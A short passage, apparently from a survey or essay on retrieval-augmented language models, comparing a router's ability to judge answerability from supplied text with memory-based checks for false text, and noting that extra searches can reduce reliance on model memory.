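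Judging the text seems easier than judging memory. On the three models for which Huq and colleagues published the details, the router accepted 69% to 86% of the answerable cases and 6% to 8% of the others, so it accepted answerable cases about 10 to 14 times as often. For Setiawan's two checks, which relied on memory to detect false text, the corresponding ratios were only 1.3 and 2.0 with good passages. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and the router had the advantage of training on similar cases, but the gap is what one would expect if models can read the supplied text more reliably than they can judge what they remember.

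A system can sometimes avoid the judgment by looking for more evidence. Setiawan suggests comparing several retrieved passages or running a second, independent search, neither of which depends on the model's memory. Fischer and colleagues' full system already searches again when it finds too little. This takes longer, and it can't help when no accessible document contains the answer or when the sources repeat the same error.
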